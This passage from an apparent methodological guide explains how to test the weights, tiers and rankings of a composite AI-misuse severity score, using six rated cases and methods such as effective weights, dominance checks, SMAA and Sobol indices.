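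Experts don't need to resolve every disagreement about weights. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) proposes measures of how valuable it is for participants to agree on a particular weight. For ranking cases 3 and 4, agreeing on how to divide the remaining weight between actor threat and impact has no value, because only the weight on model contribution affects their order.

Some researchers show the disagreement in their published results. In *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019), Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues took preferences from university, government and industry experts and reported the probability that each country takes each rank.

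### Nominal and effective weights

A component's weight may not show how much it influences the ranking, even if everyone accepts the weight. If all cases have the same rating on a component, that component adds the same number of points to every score and doesn't affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work a weight of 1/3 each. They measure each component's influence by its squared correlation with the total, which is the share of the total's variance that the component can account for by itself. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1. The total then has a variance of (7 + 1 + 1) ÷ 9 = 1, and the squared correlation is 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/63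 for these two, but its own formula for uncorrelated components gives 1/9.) Publications therefore largely determine the ranking, although the dean meant all three to matter equally.

Giving the components the same spread doesn't give them equal influence on the overall score. If all three variances are 1 and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the overall score is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. Teaching and administration have more influence because staff who do well on one tend to do well on the other.

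Adjusting the weights to balance each component's influence can make the formula look unfair. In another version of the story, from Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, the dean adds only teaching hours, with a variance of 116, and publications, with a variance of 614, so publications mostly determine the score. The dean changes the weights to 0.7 for teaching and 0.3 for publications, so their contributions to the variance are nearly equal, at about 57 and 55. A professor sees the new weights and complains that the department disregards publishing.

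Paruolo and colleagues tested six published indices with a more general version of the squared correlation that also allows for curved relationships. It measures how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one component were fixed. They also asked whether any set of positive weights could give the components the importance that the developers had stated.

| Index | Stated weights | Measured influence | Attainable with positive weights? |
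|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10 or 20 percent per indicator | 14 to 19 percent each, scaled to total 100 | No |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | 20 percent for the ratio of teachers to students | About 9 percent, scaled to total 100 | No |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 11 to 33 percent | Nearly equal: fixing any indicator cuts variance by 78 to 84 percent | No |
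| Human Development Index, 2010 | Three equal parts | Nearly equal, 84 to 90 percent | Not tested |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Five equal parts | 76 percent for the rule of law, 50 to 63 for the rest | No |
| Sustainable Society Index, 2008 | Two parts at 2/7 each, three at 1/7 | About two-thirds for one of the larger parts, a tenth for the other | Yes |

Paruolo and colleagues found that in four of the five indices they tested, correlations among the components meant that matching their stated importance would have required at least one negative weight. In the 2009 Human Development Index, country rankings were so similar across the indicators that they call the weights "little more than cosmetic". Positive weights could match the stated importance in the Sustainable Society Index, but only by assigning 0.41 and 0.16 to its two larger parts, which were meant to count equally.

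### Effective weights in the six cases

For a misuse score, the most convenient measure of influence is the share of the score's variance that each component supplies:

effective weight = nominal weight × covariance of the component with the score ÷ variance of the score

Here the score is on the same 0-to-10 scale as the ratings. The covariance shares always add up to 1, so a builder can compare them with the nominal weights. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure because a covariance share can be negative, and a negative share of variance is meaningless. None is negative in the six cases. The table gives both measures at the baseline weights, where the variance of the score is 3.47.

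| Component | Nominal weight | Variance of ratings | Covariance with score | Effective weight | Squared correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor threat | 35% | 6.25 | 3.78 | 38% | 0.66 |
| Model contribution | 35% | 4.47 | 1.97 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Impact | 30% | 7.81 | 4.87 | 42% | 0.88 |

Model contribution is the only component specific to AI, and it affects the scores least, although no component has a higher nominal weight. Its ratings vary less than the others, and they are almost unrelated to actor threat (a correlation of −0.05) and only weakly related to impact (0.28). Actor threat and impact are strongly correlated (0.80), so they push scores in the same direction. Deleting model contribution would change the order of the six cases in only one place, moving case 5 ahead of case 3.

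Effective weights depend on the set of cases. Without case 1, the share for model contribution falls to 14 percent. Outsiders can't compute the effective weights in ARiES without the individual ratings. Guru and colleagues report that removing technical sophistication leaves the top six actors in the same order and gives a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original scores across all 832 actors. They reasonably present this as evidence that the highest scores don't depend on sophistication, but one would also expect this result if sophistication had a small effective weight and hardly influenced the original ranking.

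### What to do about a component that hardly counts

A low effective weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If experts accepted the exchange rates, model contribution may account for only 20 percent of the variance because these cases differ less on it. It is a problem when readers take "35 percent" to mean 35 percent of the influence, or when the builder wants a score that separates cases by what the AI system did.

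Paruolo and colleagues suggest trying different nominal weights and choosing the set with the smallest gap between intended and actual importance, but this can distort the trade-offs between components. For the six cases, weights of 0.33, 0.46 and 0.21 give effective weights of 35, 35 and 30 percent, but they make one point of model contribution worth more than two points of impact. The investigator in the exchange valued it at three-fifths of a point. The weights would also need adjusting whenever the mix of cases changed, so scores from different periods would no longer be comparable. On the squared-correlation measure, matching 35, 35 and 30 percent requires a weight of −0.28 on impact, so a case would lose points for doing more harm.

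Changing the scale makes sense when ratings bunch together because the anchors are too coarse. The interface points in ARiES are a likely example, since most of the actors used the same tool. Anchors based on how many steps of an attack the model completed without a person might separate those accounts better. After changing the anchors, the builder has to repeat the swing questions, because a rating point no longer means what it did.

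Merging two components makes sense if they are correlated because raters count the same facts in both. Correlation without double counting isn't a reason to merge them. To merge actor threat and impact, for example, the builder could average them into one component and give it half the weight, leaving the other half for model contribution, whose effective weight would then be about 42 percent. Dropping a component is reasonable when it barely affects the ranking and nobody would miss the information. People would miss model contribution, because without it the formula would score cybercrime in general.

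Restating what the score measures is the easiest fix, and it leaves the old values of a score already in use unchanged. Paruolo and colleagues advise developers to tell users the actual importance of each component and not to present nominal weights as importance. For the six cases, the builder would publish the actual importance of the components (38, 20 and 42 percent) beside their nominal weights (35, 35 and 30), describe the score as mainly a measure of dangerous actors and the harm they do, and report the average model contribution separately.

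## Test which rankings and tiers survive other weights

All three experts' weights rank case 1 first and cases 5 and 6 last, but they disagree on the order of cases 2, 3 and 4. The investigator's and the threat-intelligence analyst's weights give 2, 4, 3, and the head of model safety's weights give 3, 4, 2. Before publishing a ranking, a builder can work out exactly which parts of it hold for every weighting in the weight set.

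### Pairs that no weights can reverse

One case dominates another if its ratings are at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. Since weights are never negative, no weighted sum can rank the dominant case below the other. Case 1, with ratings of 9, 8 and 9, dominates case 4, with 5, 6 and 6. The six cases form 15 pairs, and one case dominates the other in seven of them. Case 1 dominates cases 2, 4, 5 and 6, and cases 3, 4 and 5 each dominate case 6.

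*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that when neither of two cases dominates the other, some weighting reverses their order. The proof puts all the weight on a component where the lower-ranked case scores higher. For example, case 1 doesn't dominate case 3, because case 3 has the higher model contribution, 9 against 8. But case 3 ranks higher only if model contribution gets at least 83 percent of the weight, and nobody has proposed a weighting like that.

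Like dominance between groups, dominance between two cases survives any recoding that keeps the levels in order, as Foster and colleagues point out.

Checking for dominance can show more than trying a few alternative weightings. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tests seven AI models on running a simulated online clothing shop. Its score weights business results at 0.7, reliability in shipping and returns at 0.2, and staying on the job for the whole period at 0.1. Every model got full marks for staying on the job. Under two other weightings, the top four models and the last one kept their places, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol changed places when the weight on reliability doubled. Gemini led by 0.552 to 0.538 under the original weights and trailed by 0.608 to 0.619 under the new ones.

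In the published component averages, one model leads on both business results and reliability in 20 of the 21 pairs of models, so this pair is the only one whose order could change with the weights. Testing three weightings could not have shown the ranking to be this stable.

The human experts' lead over the best model is less secure. The experts averaged 0.708, against 0.700 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They were ahead on reliability (0.944 against 0.852) and slightly behind on business results (0.599 against 0.614). If the third weight stays at 0.1, DeepSeek takes the lead once the weight on reliability falls below about 0.13. The weight check in *StoreBench* covers only the models, so it doesn't test this comparison, which most needed checking.

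### Check the corners of the weight set

Whether the other eight pairs can reverse depends on how far the weights may move. A simple test lets each baseline weight move by up to 0.10 while the total stays at 1. The weights for actor threat and model contribution can then range from 0.25 to 0.45, and the weight for impact from 0.20 to 0.40. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) define a weight set similarly, assuming agreement on a minimum and maximum weight for each component.

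The builder has to check only the six corners of this set. At each corner, one weight is 0.10 above its baseline, another is 0.10 below, and the third is unchanged. The gap between two cases' scores is linear in the weights, so it is smallest at a corner. If one case outscores another at all six corners, it does so under every weighting in the set.

| Weights (*w*ₐ, *w*ₘ, *w*ᵢ) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
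|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 86.5 | 59.5 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 44.5 | 24.0 |
| 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | 87.5 | 64.5 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 45.5 | 22.0 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 86.5 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 25.0 |
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | 85.5 | 55.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 27.0 |
| 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 85.5 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 43.5 | 26.0 |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
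| 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | 87.5 | 63.5 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 21.0 |

Twelve of the 15 pairs have the same order in every row. Dominance settles seven of them, and the other five are case 1 over case 3, case 2 over cases 5 and 6, and cases 3 and 4 over case 5. Only the three pairs among cases 2, 3 and 4 can reverse. All three reverse at weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, which changes the order from 2, 4, 3 to 3, 4, 2.

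The weight set from the previous section lets each weight range from 0.25 to 0.45, so it includes the investigator's weight of 0.42 on impact, which the ±0.10 set narrowly excludes. Its six corners give the same twelve settled pairs and the same highest and lowest scores for cases 2, 3 and 4, so the choice between the two sets makes no difference here.

A team with time to investigate one case should open case 1, and a team with time for four should open cases 1 to 4, whatever the weights. The weights matter only to a team with time for two or three cases.

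Limits of this kind produce 6 corners for three components, 20 for six and 252 for ten. The builder can find the worst corner for any one pair without checking them all, by moving as much weight as the limits allow from the components where the higher-ranked case leads by the most to those where it leads by the least or trails. If that case still leads overall, no weighting in the set reverses the pair. A computer can do this for all 345,696 pairs among Anthropic's 832 accounts.

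The same check works for group averages. Anthropic could take the average component ratings of the accounts that used AI for lateral movement and of those that didn't, then find the smallest and largest gap in average score that other weights would give.

### Tiers

Suppose the high tier begins at 55. At the baseline weights, cases 1, 2 and 4 reach it and case 3 misses it by one point. Each case's score is also linear in the weights, so the columns of the corner table give its full range.

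| Case | Baseline score | Range | Tier with a cut-off of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 85.5 to 87.5 | Always high |
| 2 | 59.5 | 54.5 to 64.5 | Depends on the weights |
| 4 | 56.5 | 55.5 to 57.5 | Always high |
| 3 | 54.0 | 48.0 to 60.0 | Depends on the weights |
| 5 | 44.5 | 40.5 to 48.5 | Never high |
| 6 | 24.0 | 21.0 to 27.0 | Never high |

Case 4 ranks below case 2 and is closer to the cut-off, but its tier is less likely to change when the weights do. Its ratings are 5, 6 and 6, so changing the weights barely affects its score. Case 2 has ratings of 8, 3 and 7, and its score falls a lot when model contribution counts for more.

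With three components and weights that can move by 0.10, a score can rise or fall by up to the difference between the case's highest and lowest ratings. That difference is 1 for case 4, 5 for case 2 and 6 for case 3. A case's tier holds if its score is further than this difference from the nearest cut-off. Cases with uneven ratings, such as a skilled group that barely used the model or a beginner who depended on it, therefore have the least secure tiers.

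### How far the weights must move to reverse a pair

The 0.10 used in the corner check is also a judgement. A builder can avoid it by calculating how much weight has to move before each pair of cases ties. The gap between two cases closes fastest when weight moves from the component where the leading case is furthest ahead to the one where it is furthest behind. Case 4 leads case 3 by two points on actor threat and trails by three on model contribution, so each 0.01 of weight moved from actor threat to model contribution closes the gap by 0.5. The gap is 2.5, so the cases tie after 0.05 has moved.

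Foster and colleagues measure the same thing in a slightly different way:

*r* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the lead at the baseline weights, and *B* is the largest lead the other case could have under any weights. The result, *r* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*), is the share of the total weight that a critic could reassign freely, with the rest keeping its baseline proportions, before the order could reverse. For cases 4 and 3, *A* is 2.5. If all the weight went to model contribution, case 3 would lead by 90 to 60, so *B* is 30 and *r* is 2.5 ÷ 32.5, or 8 percent. When one case dominates, *B* is zero and *r* is 100 percent.

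| Pair | Lead at baseline | Weight that must move to tie them | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 over 3 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 2 over 4 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 2 over 3 | 5.5 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 3 over 5 | 9.5 | 0.14 | 24% |
| 2 over 5 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 4 over 5 | 12.0 | 0.24 | 55% |
| 1 over 3 | 32.5 | 0.48 | 76% |
| 2 over 6 | 35.5 | 0.51 | 78% |
| The seven pairs with dominance | 20.5 to 62.5 | No amount is enough | 100% |

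The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it survives other weights. Case 2's lead over case 3 is more than twice case 4's, but moving 0.05 of weight from actor threat to model contribution ties all three at 57. Case 5 leads case 6 by 20.5 and stays ahead under any weights, but some weights erase case 2's lead of 35.5 over case 6.

Foster and colleagues found the same in the 2004 Human Development Index, which gave equal weights to health, education and standard of living. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three components, so its lead holds under any weights. Canada scored higher than Ireland on health, and *r* for that pair is only 14 percent.

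Across all 177 countries, 69.7 percent of pairs had a fixed order under any weights, and about 92 percent had an *r* of at least 25 percent. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs were fixed, and 25 had an *r* below 25 percent. Most pairs in a long list are far apart, which makes the list look more stable than it is among the leading countries. A developer that reports its ten worst misuse cases should therefore calculate *r* for those ten rather than the whole list.

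*Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings* (Permanyer, 2012) defines a distance between rankings and uses it to study how quickly rankings diverge as the set of admissible weights grows. In the running example, the divergence is sudden. No pair reverses if up to 0.05 of weight can move, but just above 0.05, all three pairs among cases 2, 3 and 4 can reverse together. Nothing else changes until 0.14. A builder who tested only shifts of 0.03 would miss these reversals and conclude that the ranking was stable.

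Low robustness is not always a fault in the score. Foster, McGillivray and Seth link the share of pairs with a fixed order to how closely the components agree in *Composite Indices*. In the example, actor threat and impact mostly agree, so 13 of the 15 pairs would have a fixed order without model contribution. Including it lowers the number to seven. Much of the ranking's sensitivity to weights therefore comes from model contribution, the one component a misuse score can't do without.

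### Random weights for long lists

A list of hundreds of cases has too many pairs to read one by one. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) summarises them by drawing thousands of random weightings from the weight set and ranking all the cases under each. The *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) describes the main outputs. The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which a case holds a given rank, and the pairwise winning index is the share in which one case beats another. Tiers require a separate version of SMAA that sorts cases into classes, which *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists.

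For weights drawn evenly from the ±0.10 set, the shares for the three cases that can change places are as follows.

| Case | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place | Score of 55 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 99% |
| 4 | 2% | 92% | 6% | 100% |
| 3 | 18% | 4% | 78% | 39% |

The shares show how often a case changes tier, which the ranges leave out. Case 2 drops out of the high tier in only about 1 percent of weightings, all near one corner. Case 3 enters the high tier in 39 percent, so calling Case 3 "medium" without qualification would be misleading.

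The builder can draw *w*ₐ and *w*ₘ at random from 0.25 to 0.45, set *w*ᵢ to whatever is left, and discard the draw if *w*ᵢ falls outside 0.20 to 0.40. About three-quarters of draws meet this condition. Drawing all three weights separately and dividing them by their total can break the limits. For example, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40 become 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44, which puts *w*ᵢ above 0.40. With many components, too few draws are valid, so analysts use "hit-and-run" sampling, which repeatedly picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random point on it within the limits. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses this method to draw 100,000 weightings for each of three ways of ranking students. For most purposes 10,000 draws are enough, since they give each share to within about one percentage point.

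The 80 percent depends on the weight set and on the assumption that every weighting in it is equally plausible, so it isn't the probability that case 2 really is the second most severe case. Case 2 beats case 4 in 83 percent of the weightings in the ±0.10 set, but in only 62.5 percent of all possible weightings. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats the distribution of the weights as part of the information about people's preferences, and an even distribution is one choice among others. The order 3, 4, 2 occurs in only 15 percent of the random draws, but it can still be someone's considered view, since one of the three experts holds weights that produce it.

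### Why a high rank correlation is weak evidence

Many builders test their weights by recomputing the scores with another set and reporting the rank correlation between the two rankings. Spearman's correlation is 0.77 between the baseline ranking of the six cases and the ranking at weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, even though the order of the three middle cases is reversed. The correlation stays high because case 1 remains at the top and cases 5 and 6 remain at the bottom.

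With a longer list, the correlation can be much higher even when cases move many places. Spearman's correlation is one minus a multiple of the average squared change in rank, so a builder can use it to calculate the typical change (the square root of that average). For 832 cases, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a typical change of 68 places.

High correlations are also what the arithmetic produces, because both scores contain the same components. Suppose that all components have the same spread and that every pair of them has a correlation of *c*. For two sets of weights *u* and *v*, each adding up to 1, the correlation between the two scores is

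[*c* + (1 − *c*) × Σ*uv*] ÷ √([*c* + (1 − *c*) × Σ*u*²] × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × Σ*v*²])

where Σ*uv* is the sum of the products of matching weights, and Σ*u*² and Σ*v*² are the sums of the squared weights. Take equal weights and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which make one component worth two and a half times as much as another. Then Σ*uv* and Σ*u*² are both 0.333, and Σ*v*² is 0.38. If the components are uncorrelated, the two scores have a correlation of 0.94. If the components have a correlation of 0.28, it rises to 0.97. A builder could therefore get a figure above 0.9 from almost any data, even after a disagreement about weights that most experts would call serious.

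Adding components usually raises the correlation between differently weighted scores further. Wilks proved in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938) that with enough positively correlated components, almost any two weightings give nearly the same result. With 20 components whose correlations with each other are 0.28, tripling the weight of half of them gives a score that correlates at 0.99 with the equally weighted one.

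Other researchers used this result to argue that weights hardly matter. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considered formulas that predict an outcome from several measurements. If the ideal weights lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 loses little accuracy. For three uncorrelated predictors, the expected loss is about 6 percent of the variance in the outcome. (Wainer's theorem gives 3 percent because the proof omits a factor of two.) Equal weights can even predict new data better than fitted weights, since they don't fit the noise in the old data. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, presents evidence that formulas with equal or otherwise non-optimal weights predict better than expert intuition.

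These results suggest that a score with rough weights can still be useful across many cases. But they concern average accuracy in predicting an outcome, and a misuse score usually has no recorded outcome to predict. They also don't show whether a particular case should rank second or fourth.

*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) goes further and applies Wilks's result to decisions made from the top of a list, such as whom to hire. It argues that the rank order stays almost constant. That seems to me too strong for misuse scores. As the Human Development Index shows, the order of a whole list can stay almost constant while most comparisons among the top ten still depend on the weights. Misuse scores also have few components, some of which barely correlate, so Wilks's conditions hold only loosely.

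### The rank check in ARiES

The rank correlation of 0.96 that Guru and colleagues found after removing technical sophistication follows almost entirely from the size of the part they removed. The full score is the sum of technical sophistication and the rest, and the two have a correlation of 0.28. If the spread (standard deviation) of sophistication is *k* times the spread of the rest, the correlation between the full score and the rest is

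(1 + 0.28*k*) ÷ √(1 + 0.56*k* + *k*²)

This formula gives a correlation of 0.96 when *k* is one-third, 0.92 when it is one-half, and 0.80 when the two spreads are equal. The formula is for ordinary correlation, which is usually close to rank correlation. Sophistication is one of four ingredients in a component worth 35 points out of 100, so its spread is plausibly about a third of the rest's. Any ingredient of that size with the same correlation would have given roughly the same figure, whether or not its weight was sensible.

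The unchanged order of the top six accounts is better evidence because it concerns particular cases that readers care about. But the top account, GTG-1002, has the maximum on every component, so no choice of weights could put another account above it. The check could therefore have changed the places of only the other five.

Removing one ingredient also doesn't test the choice of 35, 35 and 30 points for the three components. Guru and colleagues don't report what happened to the tiers, although their main finding about the year is that the share of accounts at medium or above rose. Anthropic has the ratings, so it could rescore the 832 accounts at the six corners and count how many change tier.

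### When the ranks hold and the tiers don't

Items can change tier even when the ranking barely changes. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions from 0 to 100 on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. The score is a weighted sum of six categories, and each tier covers 20 points. Rost tried several other weightings. Changing the two largest weights by five percentage points kept the rank correlation above 0.99 and moved at most two jurisdictions to another tier. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.995 and moved one jurisdiction.

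The most extreme weighting gave 30 percent each to research environment and adaptive capacity, and 10 percent to each of the other four categories. The rank correlation was still 0.957, but ten of the 31 jurisdictions changed tier, so the tiers were less stable than the ranks under these weights. But Rost advises readers to rely on the tiers more than on the exact ranks, because repeated scoring of the same jurisdiction gave different results.

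This happens because jurisdictions average about 50 on the two categories that gained weight, and between 17 and 38 on the other four. The extreme weighting therefore raises the average total from 33 to about 40, where the "partially prepared" tier begins. Recomputing the totals from the published category scores shows that at least nine jurisdictions, including Austria, Spain and Norway, move up into that tier. A rank correlation can't detect this, because a rise shared by all the scores doesn't change their order.

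If the cut-off had also moved up to keep the tier at eight members, only France would have left and only the Netherlands would have entered. Most of the ten changes therefore came from a general rise in scores. The same can happen to a misuse score when weight moves to a component with generally higher ratings. In the six cases, moving 0.10 of weight from impact to model contribution raises the average score by one point, because the average rating is 4.8 for impact and 5.8 for model contribution.

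A builder should count how many cases change tier under other weights, both with the published cut-offs and with cut-offs that keep each tier the same size. The count with the published cut-offs matters more when a tier triggers an action such as a police referral, because if scores generally rose by a few points, more cases would be referred even if their order stayed the same.

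## Test all the choices together

Testing only the weights leaves the ratings, the scales and the decision to add the weighted ratings unchanged, although a reasonable person could have set each of them differently. Suppose 0.03 of weight moves from actor threat to model contribution. Case 2's lead over case 3 shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.2. If the weights stay the same but a second rater gives case 3 an impact of 5 instead of 4, the lead shrinks to 2.5. A builder who tries the two changes separately will see the order hold each time and report that neither matters, but if both happen, case 3 leads by 0.8.

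### What separate tests miss

Most people test the choices in a formula one at a time. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of how analysts test models of investment decisions, most people outside the speciality take "sensitivity analysis" to mean changing one variable while the others stay fixed.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to show how few combinations of inputs are covered by changing one input at a time. Three uncertain inputs can be drawn as the three dimensions of a cube, with the analyst's preferred values at the centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but misses the corners, where several inputs differ from their preferred values at once. All the tested points lie inside a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs,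 the matching sphere fills a quarter of one percent of the space. Saltelli and colleagues accept the one-at-a-time method only for models proven to be linear.

When the ratings are fixed, a weighted sum is linear in the weights, so checking the corners of the weight set was enough in the previous section. Once the ratings can change too, the effect of changing a rating depends on the weights, and vice versa. An extra point of impact adds 3 points of severity at a weight of 0.30 and 4 points at a weight of 0.40. Statisticians call this an interaction. It is stronger for ranks than for scores, because a rank doesn't change until the gap between two scores closes completely. In the example above, neither change affects the order by itself, but together they reverse it.

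### The procedure

Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the results spread when all the choices vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the spread. A joint test does both with the same set of recalculations.

1. List every choice that a reasonable person could have made differently, with its alternatives. For the running example the list might look like this.

| Choice | Alternatives to draw from |
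|---|---|
| Ratings | Each rating, plus or minus the error range that raters showed (1 point for actor threat and model contribution, 2 for impact) |
| Missing values | Any value in the interval that the evidence allows |
| Scaling | Levels as rated, or stretched so that steps near the top are larger |
| Weights | Any weighting in the weight set |
| Way of combining | Weighted sum or weighted geometric mean |
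| Component left out | None, actor threat or impact (never model contribution) |

2. Let a random number pick the alternative. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *State-of-the-Art Report on Simulation and Indicators*, call such a number a trigger. If it falls below 0.5, for instance, the program adds the components, and otherwise it takes the geometric mean. A choice with no serious alternative should stay fixed.

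3. Exclude combinations that make no sense. The geometric mean can't take z-scores, for example, because below-average cases have negative ones. The simplest solution is to merge the two choices into one, with a list of permitted pairs.

4. Draw weights as complete sets. Nardo and colleagues had 20 people assign weights, and their program drew a person at random and used all of that person's weights. Drawing each weight separately could have produced a mixture that none of the 20 would have defended.

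5. Draw all the choices at once, recompute every case's score and rank, and repeat this thousands of times. When a component drops out, rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

6. Report the median rank of each case, the ranks at the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of draws in which it reaches each tier.

7. Divide the variance of the results among the choices, as described next.

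### Sobol indices

The usual way to divide the variance is to compute two numbers for each choice, called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let *Y* be the result of interest, such as a case's rank or the gap between two cases, and let *X*ᵢ be one of the choices.

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone settled that choice and left the others open:

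*S*ᵢ = variance of [the average of *Y* when *X*ᵢ is fixed] ÷ variance of *Y*

To compute it directly, an analyst would fix the choice at one alternative, average the result over everything else, repeat this for each alternative, and take the variance of those averages.

The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone settled every choice except this one:

*T*ᵢ = average of [the variance of *Y* when everything except *X*ᵢ is fixed] ÷ variance of *Y*

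A choice's total index includes its own effect and all its interactions with other choices. If there are no interactions, each choice's total index equals its first-order index, and the first-order indices add up to 1. If there are interactions, the first-order indices add up to less than 1 and the total indices add up to more than 1.

The OECD handbook uses the first-order index to pick which choice to settle first, since settling the one with the highest index is expected to narrow the results most. It uses the total index to find choices that can be left at any of their alternatives, because a choice with a total index close to zero hardly affects the result, even in combination with others. A low first-order index isn't enough for this, since it doesn't rule out those combined effects.

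Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) describe *sensobol*, a package for the statistics language R, and give formulas that a programmer can copy.

1. Make two tables of random numbers between 0 and 1, *A* and *B*. Each has *N* rows and one column for each choice.
2. For each choice *i*, make a copy of *A* and replace its column *i* with column *i* of *B*. Call the copy *C*ᵢ.
3. Treat every row of every table as one set of choices, and compute *Y* for it.
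4. Take *V*, the variance of all the results from *A* and *B* together.
5. Going row by row, compute

*S*ᵢ = average of [*Y*(*B*) × (*Y*(*C*ᵢ) − *Y*(*A*))] ÷ *V*

*T*ᵢ = average of [(*Y*(*A*) − *Y*(*C*ᵢ))²] ÷ 2*V*

The total index for choice *i* compares each row of *A* with the same row of *C*ᵢ. The two rows differ only in choice *i*, so any difference between their results comes from that choice. The other choices change from one pair of rows to the next. The first-order index compares matching rows of *B* and *C*ᵢ, which share only choice *i*. The more closely their results move together, the more that choice alone determines the result.

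With *k* choices, the recipe takes *N* × (*k* + 2) runs. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial, puts *N* at up to a few thousand. With six choices and *N* = 2,000 rows, that is 16,000 runs. Scoring 832 accounts in each run means about 13 million small sums, which an ordinary computer finishes quickly. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) explains that also finding the interaction of every pair of choices takes *N* × (2*k* + 2) runs, or 28,000 here.

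The recipe assumes that the columns are independent, but three weights that must add up to 1 depend on one another. The whole weighting therefore has to be treated as one choice and swapped as a unit. The rating errors also need to share a column, because 832 accounts with three ratings each would otherwise need 2,496 columns. That one column can hold a seed number from which the program generates all the errors.

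### A two-by-two example

With two choices and two alternatives each, the indices can be calculated without simulation. Suppose the weights are either the baseline ones or 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and the builder either adds the components or takes their geometric mean. The table gives case 2's lead in points for all four combinations.

| | Sum, baseline weights | Sum, other weights | Geometric mean, baseline weights | Geometric mean, other weights |
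|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2 over case 3 | +5.5 | −3.5 | +6.5 | −2.0 |
| Case 2 over case 4 | +3.0 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −6.2 |

In the first row, the four leads average 1.625 and have a variance of 19.55. Averaged over the two ways of combining, case 2 leads by 6.0 at the baseline weights and trails by 2.75 at the others. Those two averages have a variance of 19.14, so the first-order index of the weights is 19.14 ÷ 19.55, or 98 percent. Averaged over the weights instead, the lead is 1.0 for the sum and 2.25 for the geometric mean. The variance of these is 0.39, so the way of combining accounts for 2 percent. The remaining 0.1 percent is the interaction. People who disagree about the order of cases 2 and 3 should therefore discuss the weights, since the choice between adding and multiplying makes little difference.

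In the second row, the way of combining ratings accounts for 58 percent of the variance and the weights account for 42 percent, because the geometric mean penalizes case 2 for its uneven ratings. The weights matter most for one pair but not the other, so the builder should compute the indices for the comparisons that readers will make.

The interaction in the second row is also close to zero, but only because the result is a gap in points. Case 2 ranks above case 4 in just one of the four combinations, the sum with baseline weights. If the result is instead coded as 1 when case 2 ranks above case 4 and 0 when it doesn't, the weights account for a third of the variance, the way of combining for a third, and their interaction for the last third. Each choice has a first-order index of 33 percent and a total index of 67 percent. The interaction appears for the same cases because one case either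 ranks above another or doesn't, with nothing in between.

The test should also include rating errors. Suppose the builder keeps the sum, draws weights evenly from the set in which each may move by up to 0.10, and lets the ratings of both cases vary independently within their error ranges, with every whole-point error equally likely. The variance of the gap then divides as follows.

| Source of variance | Cases 2 and 3 | Cases 3 and 4 |
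|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 69% | 89% |
| Weights | 29% | 9% |
| Interaction of the two | 2% | 2% |

Case 2 ranks above case 3 in 81 percent of draws when only the weights vary, and in about 70 percent when the ratings vary too. Impact has the widest error range and accounts for more than half of the ratings' share of the uncertainty. A builder who wants a firmer ranking of these cases would gain more from clearer impact anchors or another rater than from more discussion of the weights.

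### The Technology Achievement Index

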